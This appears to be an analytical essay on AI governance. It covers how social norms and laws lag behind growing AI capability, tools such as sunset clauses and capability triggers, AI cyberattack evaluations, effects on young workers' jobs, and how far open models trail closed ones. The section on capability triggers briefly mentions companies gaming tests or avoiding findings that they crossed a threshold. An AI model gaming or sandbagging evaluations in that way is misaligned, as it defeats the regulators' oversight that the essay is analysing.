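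These accounts suggest better ways to look for AI norms than counting what people do. Bicchieri notes that personal beliefs often fail to predict behaviour, so a survey asking teachers whether they personally approve of AI-written lesson plans may not show what they will do. What people think their group approves of predicts behaviour much better. *Technohybridism* (2026), which discusses patterns of meaning that people adopt from machines, lists three signs that a pattern has become a norm: correction, expectation and codification. ICML has a written rule on AI in peer review and penalised people who broke it, which is evidence of codification and correction but not of what reviewers expect of one another.

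### Why a snapshot can mislead

Young describes an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which groups of 24 to 96 people had to name a face in a photograph. In each round, the experimenters paired people up and rewarded pairs who suggested the same name. When anyone could be paired with anyone, a typical group had a dominant name by round 10, and that name had displaced all the others by round 24. When people were paired only with their four nearest neighbours on a ring, a typical group had split into five local conventions by round 10. An observer at round 4 would have had little basis for predicting either result.

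A bargaining experiment by Edoardo Gallo, which Young also describes, shows that even when a group settles on a norm, it can be hard to predict which one. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 tokens. In 11 of 13 trials, nearly all the buyers came to demand the same number, but that number ranged from 9 to 14 across trials. Young finds a similar pattern among American doctors, who treat some conditions very differently from region to region without any significant difference in costs. Two universities could likewise end up with different lasting norms about the same LLM.

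Norms also tend to change suddenly. Foot binding was a norm in China for many centuries, then almost disappeared within a generation. Young attributes such changes to positive feedback, in which each person who switches makes switching more attractive to the next.

To see how this could work with AI, suppose that a profession has a customary way of working and that a new way, built around agents, is worth *b* times as much to two colleagues who both use it. Colleagues who work in different ways get nothing out of working together. A person then gains by switching once the share of colleagues using the new way exceeds 1/(1 + b). Suppose also that better models double *b* every year:

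| Year | Value of the new way (old way = 1) | Share of users at which others switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |

If 5% of the profession always experiments with the new way, nobody else switches for more than four years. Then the required share falls below 5%, and everyone else has a reason to switch at once. In year 4, a few months before the old norm collapsed, a survey would still find 95% of people following it.

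*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* found that a threshold model accurately predicted norm change in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants could set the penalty for non-conformity, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. Researchers can control the payoffs in a laboratory, but nobody knows the payoffs in a real profession, so a threshold model can explain why a norm might tip but can hardly be used to predict when.

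Laws do not always change a norm either. Duelling was generally illegal, but men still feared losing the respect of their peers if they refused to fight. Jindani and Young cite an estimate that more than a third of duels in early nineteenth-century France ended in a death.

### A simple model of the lag

A few lines of mathematics show how far a norm might fall behind. Let c be capability measured in doublings, so that a model with c = 3 is eight times as capable as one with c = 0. Let n be the level of capability that the norm suits, on the same scale. Capability doubles once every D months, and the norm moves towards it at a speed proportional to the gap:

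c = t/D

dn/dt = (c − n)/T

Here t is time in months and T is the adjustment time. If capability stopped growing, the norm would close 63% of the gap in time T and 86% in twice that time. While capability keeps growing, the gap widens until the norm moves as fast as capability does. At that point (c − n)/T equals 1/D, so the gap is

c − n = T/D

The norm then suits the models that existed exactly T months ago. With T at 24 months and D at 4, it is six doublings behind, or 64-fold. The table gives the gap for other values:

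| Adjustment time | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 years | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

If agents have a time horizon of 16 hours, meaning they can do tasks that take a person that long, a norm that is 64-fold behind suits agents that can do 15-minute tasks. For example, an office might have a custom that a colleague reads everything an agent produces. That is a reasonable check on 15 minutes' worth of work, but properly checking two days' worth that way would take the colleague much of a day.

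The gap also grows gradually. Suppose a norm fitted the models of November 2022 and capability doubled every four months afterwards. With a two-year adjustment time, the norm would be 3.8 doublings behind after two years and 5.2 after four, and the gap would still be growing. Four years of history would therefore be too short to show where the gap settles, even if this model of adjustment were correct.

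Adjustment times are hard to measure. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions an international standard for managing AI risk that took four to five years to develop. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, considered that far too long. But people might change their habits in more or less time than it takes to write one standard. The reversals of rules since 2020 don't provide a value for T either, because most of them had causes other than better models.

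### Where the model breaks down

The lag model applies only to norms that depend on AI capability. The rule that authors are responsible for what they publish, for example, does not become 64 times less suitable when language models improve 64-fold. More capable language models may make the rule harder to enforce or follow, but the gap calculated by the lag model would not measure that difficulty.

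Even when a norm depends on capability, people respond to the models they know. Almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, most users were not choosing them. These users' norms may have adjusted quickly to the models they used but still been far behind what the most capable models could do.

The figure of 64 also depends on the assumption that people react to doublings. If the norm instead closed the gap in raw capability at the same rate, current models would settle at about 5 times the capability that the norm suits (1 + (T/D) × ln 2). Nobody has good evidence about which version is more accurate, and both would be wrong for a norm that stays fixed for years and then changes suddenly. The model is most useful for showing how the lag depends on adjustment time and the pace of capability growth, not for forecasting how outdated a particular norm will become.

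People can also reduce the lag by forecasting. Lawmakers who expect a bill to take two years could write it for the models they expect by then. Suppose they expect capabilities to double every seven months, but the doubling takes only four. When the rule took effect, it would be 2.6 doublings, or about sixfold, out of date, compared with six doublings, or 64-fold, if they had written it for the models available when they started. The forecast would have removed more than half of the lag, measured in doublings. If they instead expected a doubling every four months and it took seven, the rule would suit models about six times as capable as the real ones, and might impose burdens to address dangers that had not yet appeared.

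### Too early to know, too late to change

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what became known as the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution they would cause.

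Norms lag partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it, and by the time anyone knows which controls would help, these groups can obstruct them.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a true dilemma. One reason to think so is that knowledge and control both change gradually, so some times to act are much better than others, even if regulators never have as much of both as they would like. Suppose regulators start with no knowledge and full control, and each year they lose half of their remaining control and half of their remaining ignorance. If the value of acting is the product of knowledge and control, the best time to act is after one year, when they have half of each.

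Waiting is less useful with LLMs than it was with cars. What a regulator learned from studying cars for five years would mostly apply to later cars too, whereas a five-year study of LLMs would begin with models that few people still use when it ends. On the other hand, a model is much easier to replace than a road network. Companies release new models every few months and can change how they work with each release. The habits and businesses that people build around LLMs are probably harder to change than the models themselves.

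Legal scholars call a related difficulty the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Gary Marchant writes that technologies are developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems therefore fall under outdated rules, and others have no meaningful oversight.

Faster lawmaking would help with the pacing problem but not with Collingridge's dilemma. In 1908, even a parliament that could pass a law in a day would not have known what to do about exhaust fumes. Likewise, lawmakers who understood a technology perfectly would still be late if each law took three years to pass.

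In *The closing window for AI governance*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations objects that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, but also that it may be premature and commit institutions to a path that does not suit how AI develops. Both criticisms can be right, because a law can come too late for the models its drafters had in mind and still come before anyone understands the next ones. The think tank's warning that the Act would be difficult to amend has proved only partly right. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses within about eight months of the Commission proposing the delay, though postponing rules is easier than changing what they require.

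### Early choices that last and the value of waiting

An early choice can last even if a better one was available, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and technology B is worth 4. Every ten users would add 1 to the value of A or 3 to the value of B. Everyone chooses A, because B stays at 4 without users. After 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with as many users.

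The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY keyboard comes from typewriters of the 1870s, whose metal type bars could jam. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. People still use it on phones, which have no type bars. David thought the Dvorak keyboard, a layout from the 1930s, was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for this was poor. If they are right, QWERTY shows that an early choice can last for more than a century, but not that the choice did much harm.

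Lock-in is a reason to act early if people would otherwise come to depend on a harmful product. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason to wait in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Nobody can restore a valley after a developer floods it for a dam, but a developer who waits can still build the dam later. When people expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has its own value, which economists call option value. Passing a permanent law gives up that value, as building the dam does.

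A small example shows how the two arguments conflict. Suppose a rule would bring a net benefit of 6 points a year if an AI product is harmful and a net cost of 4 points a year if it is harmless. Both are equally likely, and after a year everyone will know which is true. The table gives the expected value of each choice over two years:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 2 |
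| Wait a year, then regulate only if the product is harmful | 3 |
| Wait a year, with an even chance that the industry can block the rule | 1.5 |
| One-year rule now, renewed only if the product is harmful | 4 |
| One-year rule now, with an even chance that nobody can remove it | 3 |

Passing a permanent rule early is worthwhile on average, but waiting is worth one point more because lawmakers can avoid a useless rule if the product turns out to be harmless. If the industry has an even chance of blocking the rule later, waiting becomes the worst choice. The disagreement about regulating early is therefore partly about whether a product's spread is harder to undo than the law that restrains it.

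A temporary rule has the highest value in the example because it protects people in the first year and preserves the choice for the second. Collingridge thought society should worry less about predicting a technology's effects and more about making decisions like this one, which it could reverse or correct. His advice is less helpful when the harm is irreversible, because the ability to regulate a product in its second year would be worth little if the product could cause a catastrophe in its first.

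### The case for general rules

Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by not writing rules about particular technologies. At a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace, the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared the subject to a "law of the horse". Many court cases involve people who sold horses, raced them or were kicked by them, but he argued that law students learn more from general courses on contracts, property and negligence. He warned that lawmakers often make mistakes, especially when technology is changing quickly, and preferred clear general rules under which people could make their own arrangements.

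The record since 2020 gives him some support, because several rules that apply to AI do not need an update when a better model comes out. Journals refused ChatGPT as an author without needing a new theory of authorship, and American courts applied a nineteenth-century principle to AI-generated images. A law against fraud covers someone who uses an LLM to cheat customers, even if the law was written before LLMs existed.

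The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that software can change what a general rule achieves. A shopkeeper who sells pornography can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not. A ban on selling it to children would therefore work in the shop but fail online, unless someone changed the software to check ages. Lessig listed law as one of four things that regulate behaviour, along with social norms, prices and "architecture", which is how people have built a place or a program.

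His argument applies to LLMs too. Teachers could once treat a competent essay as fairly good evidence that a student understood the subject. A rule against cheating still means what it did, but an essay is now much weaker evidence that a student followed it. Easterbrook's argument therefore works better for rules about who is responsible, and Lessig's for how to check whether people follow them.

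In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the work that specific and general rules require. A specific rule, such as a speed limit, takes lawmakers more work to write, but a general rule, which Kaplow calls a standard, takes more work each time someone applies it, as with "drive safely". Suppose a specific AI rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour per case to apply, while a general one takes 10 hours to write and 4 hours per case. The specific rule takes less work overall if it lasts for more than 30 cases. If new models make it obsolete after 20, the general rule takes less, at 90 hours compared with 120. Faster change therefore favours general rules, even if specific ones would be clearer.

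*Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011) discusses regulating new technologies through broad principles. But a principle such as "take reasonable care" depends on a shared idea of what is reasonable, and courts often look to the customs of a trade for guidance. If those customs are years behind the technology, a general rule can lag as much as a specific one, though the lag is harder to see.

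### When norms change the pace

In the lag model, capability grows at the same rate whatever people do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes influence in both directions, with people adapting to AI systems while user feedback, organisations and regulators change the systems. If companies slow down as the gap between capability and norms grows, the gap will settle at a lower level. Suppose capability would normally double three times a year, but each doubling of capability in the gap reduces growth by half a doubling a year. With a two-year adjustment time, the gap would settle at three doublings instead of six, and capability would double 1.5 times a year.

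Scientists have slowed their own field before. In July 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety conditions for most of the work. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers became less worried about the risks.

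Asilomar is encouraging evidence that a norm can hold back research, but the circumstances were easier than they are for AI. The biologists belonged to a small community that relied heavily on public grants, so a few agencies could enforce the guidelines. AI companies have far more money at stake and more rivals, some in other countries. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies can pause for a while on their own, but it is too early to say whether each now expects the other to do so, which a norm would require on Bicchieri's account.

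Norms can also speed up technological change. If researchers expect one another to publish their methods, every laboratory can build on the best ideas. If investors expect a new flagship model every few months, a company that skips one may have to explain why.

Waiting for AI to settle down before making any rules also has consequences. In the lag model, no stable moment arrives while capability keeps doubling, and people form habits in the meantime. If a school has no policy on LLMs, its students and the companies that make the software decide how the students use them. Those habits may then become a reference point, as age 65 did for retirement, even if nobody planned them.

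Waiting can still be right when a bad rule would do more damage than a year without one. New York City's schools would have lost little by spending a few months studying ChatGPT before deciding whether to block it. The case for waiting is weaker if nobody uses the time to gather evidence, because the value of keeping options open comes from learning something before choosing.

### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

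Lawmakers who want to act early but keep their options open have several tools. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A scheduled review requires officials to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force. A capability trigger makes a rule apply when a model passes a test or exceeds some other threshold.

| Tool | When the rule changes | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
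|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | On a fixed date | The rule ends | Opponents only have to delay renewal |
| Scheduled review | After officials decide to change it | The rule stays the same | Officials may review it and change nothing |
| Capability trigger | When a model crosses the threshold | The stricter rule applies | The test may be wrong, or companies may game it |

A sunset clause reduces the risk of permanent lock-in but does not remove it. Congress gave its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons a ten-year limit, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Congress also attached expiry dates to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, but made most of them permanent in 2006. By then, the agencies that used the powers had an interest in keeping them. A sunset clause suits a rule that may turn out to be unnecessary, but it is a poor choice for protection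 against a rare disaster, because several years without one could persuade lawmakers to let the rule lapse even if the danger has not changed.

How well a scheduled review works depends on how often it happens. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, with a wider review of the Act every four years. If capability doubled every four months and officials updated a rule perfectly at each review, a yearly review would leave the rule 1.5 doublings behind on average. A review every four years would leave it six behind, the same as a norm with a two-year adjustment time. In practice the average gap would be larger, because changing a law takes more work after the review.

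Capability triggers don't require anyone to predict dates, because the stricter rule applies sooner if progress speeds up. But somebody has to choose a measure that will still mean the same thing when a model reaches it. Test scores can depend heavily on the harness, and better training methods allow a strong model to stay under a compute threshold. A company that runs its own tests also has a reason to avoid finding that it has crossed a threshold that triggers costly requirements.

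Lawmakers can combine the tools to make up for some of these weaknesses. A trigger could start a review instead of a ban, so that a faulty test would waste a few weeks of officials' time rather than keep a safe model off the market. For more dangerous capabilities, the trigger could impose temporary restrictions that expire after six months unless the review confirms the danger. That would protect people during the review, but it would work only if officials had access to the model and could finish within six months.

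## Where security, work and open models might settle

How long a temporary rule should last depends partly on whether AI's effects will settle. One theory of conflict suggests that better AI will help attackers first and defenders later, and so far AI systems have become much better at attacking computer networks. Economists have described how new kinds of work can replace the work that machines take over. So far, employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. Open models, which anyone can download, might stay a few months behind closed ones, and the best trailed by about four months in early 2026. None of these measures has held steady long enough to show that it has settled.

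### Balances at rest and in motion

An equilibrium persists because no party gains by changing its behaviour alone, but it can still involve movement. Some equilibria are static, such as drivers in Britain keeping to the left. Others are like two runners who stay 20 metres apart for a whole race only because both keep running. While models keep improving, most equilibria involving AI will be of this moving kind.

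A runner who stays 20 metres behind another may be following, or the two may just happen to run at the same speed. An observer can tell which only when the first runner speeds up. If the distance soon returns to 20 metres, the second runner is following.

### Why attackers may gain first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They used contest success functions, formulas that give the attacker's chance of success for each combination of investments. In simple models of both invasions and cyberattacks, increasing investment on both sides favoured attackers when investment was low and defenders when it was high.

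In the cyberattack model, software contains a limited number of flaws, and an attacker needs one that the defender has not found and fixed. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. With enough searching, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the defender finds every flaw and the attacker has none left to use.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find each flaw with probability p. On average, the attacker finds 20 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender misses, and the chance of finding at least one such flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))²⁰.

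| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Attacker's chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

The two sides are equally skilled in every row, yet the attacker does very well in all the middle rows. When both sides find 90% of the flaws, the defender is no safer than when both find 10%. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that such effects may help to explain the consequences of AI that essentially scales up existing abilities, and searching for flaws seems a good candidate for such an ability.

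The example holds the number of flaws constant, but developers keep adding code. Suppose they introduce 100 new flaws a month and defenders remove a quarter of the existing ones. The total settles at 400, where removals equal additions. If better AI lets defenders remove half each month, the total falls to 200. But if AI also doubles the amount of code developers add each month, and the new code is no safer, the total returns to 400. Defenders could therefore improve indefinitely without reaching the bottom of the table.

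The example also depends on defenders fixing a flaw as soon as they find it. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders found first if the fix takes too long to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which an open model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* objects more broadly that the effects of any such balance depend more on strategy and politics than on technology. For instance, a government able to disable another country's hospitals may hold back for fear of retaliation. This is a good reason not to predict the number of attacks from the number of flaws. The objection applies less to criminals whom nobody can identify or arrest.

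### Faster progress in attack tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' 80% time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes considerable changes in its estimate of how quickly these horizons double. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a separate estimate using METR's method and a 50% success rate.

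| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether they belonged to a new, faster trend, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. The earlier figure of 4.7 months is more robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

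On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results from its hardest simulated company network so far, which had stronger security than the network Mythos Preview first completed in April and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*, the British AI minister said that nobody had expected a model to pass until 2027.

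AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team defended the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The result is strong evidence of attack skill against undefended networks, but little evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, because the same skill can help defenders find flaws. Nobody knows which row of the table describes real software.

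AISI plans tests with active defenders, which would measure attack and defence together. The two would be in a moving balance if attackers and defenders both used the newest models and the cost of a successful attack stayed about the same over several generations. Software would be approaching a state of rest if each stronger model found fewer serious flaws than the last in the same well-checked program.

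Counts of attacks would be a poorer guide, because they also depend on how often attackers try. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes a similar point about war. Deaths depend partly on how often countries fight, so the lack of a long-run trend in deaths need not be a sign of a stable balance, although some people had taken it as one. Recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry show that attackers use these tools, but not whether a typical attempt now succeeds more often.

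### Tasks lost and tasks created

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a collection of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. Companies also invent new tasks in which people have an advantage, and these restore demand for labour.

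Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks, of which people do 60 and earn 60% of income. If machines take over six of those tasks, people's share falls to 54%. If companies then create six new tasks for people, which replace six old tasks that machines did, the share returns to 60%. But the people who lost the old tasks may not be the ones who get the new ones.

Workers can gain even if their share of income falls. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people buy more, and some of that demand is for work that people still do. In the example, where workers' share falls from 60% to 54%, output has to grow by about 11% (60/54 − 1) to keep their total income unchanged. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces may not raise output that much.

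In the model, the economy can correct itself. When automation pushes wages down relative to the cost of machines, further automation saves less money and creating new tasks for people becomes more profitable. Automation and the creation of new tasks can then advance at the same speed. This correction fails if machines become so cheap that replacing people is profitable no matter how far wages fall.

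Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both forces for the United States in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019):

| Period | Displacement per year | Effect of new tasks per year | Net effect on labour demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

The forces nearly cancelled each other out for 40 years, then did not for the next 30. This change began well before LLMs became common, and it shows that such a balance can end even after lasting for decades.

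In the model, people are better than machines at new tasks. This was a safe assumption about industrial robots, which engineers have to redesign for each kind of work, but it is less safe for LLMs, because a user can give one a new task by describing it. If agents learned each new task as quickly as people did, inventing tasks would no longer restore demand for labour. New work also took a long time to appear in the past. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist 78 years earlier, in 1940.

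### The 19% gap for young workers

The most detailed evidence about displacement by LLMs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed firms that employed between 3.5 and 5 million people a month and divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks an LLM could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

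Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and overall employment grew by 6%. Young people's total employment fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. The evidence so far therefore points to a change in who gets exposed jobs, without widespread job losses.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, so employment would take years to show the full effect. Suppose firms hire everyone at 22, employ them until they turn 26, and permanently cut hiring by 20%. After a year, one of the four age groups is 20% smaller, so employment is 5% lower. It is 10% lower after two years and 20% lower after four. The measured gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, but a single cut in hiring could produce that even if AI's effect had stopped growing. If firms made such a cut in early 2023, the gap should level off around early 2027.

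It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates instead. The economists Lambert and Schindler point to remote work. Exposed jobs are often office jobs that people can do from home, and firms may be less willing to hire beginners when nobody is nearby to teach them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. Their test covers firms with records since 2018 and compares only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, so its starting figure differs slightly from 19%.

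| Comparison adjusted for | Gap for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work, by Lambert and Schindler's measure | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All of these | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work accounts for about 15% of it. Lambert and Schindler's explanation could therefore be a contributing cause, but not the main one unless their measure misses much of what matters about remote work.

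Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference. With all the adjustments, the 95% interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to a lead of 3, so the remaining gap could be zero. But LLMs are good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so they may affect graduates most. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap exists in jobs that do not require a degree, so a general slump in demand for graduates is a less complete explanation.

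Young workers' employment fell in jobs where people mainly had Claude do tasks for them, but not where they mainly used it to help with their own work. This fits the task model well, and interest rates or remote work would not predict it. But employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

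If the gap stops at around 20%, entry-level employment in exposed jobs will have settled at a lower level relative to other jobs. The balance that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe would also require firms to create tasks for people as fast as they automate old ones. Signs of that balance would include young workers moving into kinds of jobs that did not exist in 2022, and labour's share of income holding steady while automation continues.

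### How far open models trail

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since January 2023, or 7 points on its capabilities index. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

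At the recent pace of 14 points a year, four months would bring fewer than 5 points, and gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch AI's generous definition of catching up, which counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled sets of test results. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The one-month rise since 2025 is smaller than the difference between the lags under these two definitions, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

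Other measurements give a range of results:

| Measurement | Models or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cybersecurity | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Open models of April and June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure is based on different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again.

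All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so comparisons of released models leave them out.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

An open model that is always four months behind can still fall further behind in what it can do. Suppose the length of task that models complete doubles every four months, and open models follow with a four-month delay:

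| Time | Closed model | Open model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| After 1 year | 64 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| After 2 years | 512 hours | 256 hours | 256 hours |

The lag stays the same, and the closed model can always complete tasks twice as long, but the difference in hours grows 64-fold. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean the closed model could complete tasks four times as long. Faster progress would also widen the gap on Epoch AI's index, where a six-month lag equals 7 points if scores rise by 14 points a year and 14 points if they rise twice as fast.

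A company choosing a model cares about the work each can do today. AISI cares more about how many months open models lag behind closed ones, because defenders can use that time to prepare with the best closed models before anyone can run similar ones without safeguards. If the lag stayed constant while progress sped up, defenders would have the same amount of time to prepare for more new abilities.

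*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model that June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago closed models reached 51, so we can't use it to predict how long open models will take to reach 60.

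### Whether open models will keep up

A simple explanation for a steady lag is that open developers copy others by reading published methods, hiring people from other laboratories, and training on the answers of stronger models (distillation). If they close the gap at a rate proportional to its size, the lag settles at a fixed number of months, as in the model of lagging norms. This assumes that the ease of copying and open developers' computing power stay constant.

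No open model led Epoch AI's index in 2025, although Mark Zuckerberg had predicted in July 2024 that Meta's open Llama models would become the industry's most advanced from that year. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without open weights. Better evidence for a closing gap comes from the narrowing that AISI measured and from price. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, so an open model can win customers without catching up.

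In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected computing power to widen the gap. He argued that the most advanced models would soon need millions of chips, and that export controls could keep those chips from China, whose companies now make most of the leading open models. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and benefits from such controls, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Copying could also become harder if laboratories publish less, as Anthropic did when it withheld the causes of its recent acceleration, or if they let only vetted customers use their strongest models.

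The case that open models will keep trailing closed ones rests mainly on past lags, which have varied. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first. AISI considers the future of the gap uncertain.

The jump in closed models' cybersecurity skills in April 2026 is a good test of whether open models follow at a stable lag. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models should match Mythos Preview's April results on AISI's tests between August and November 2026. If they take a year, the earlier lag reflected a period of steadier progress rather than a stable gap. Even if open models do match those results, they would have to catch up again after the next jump, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.
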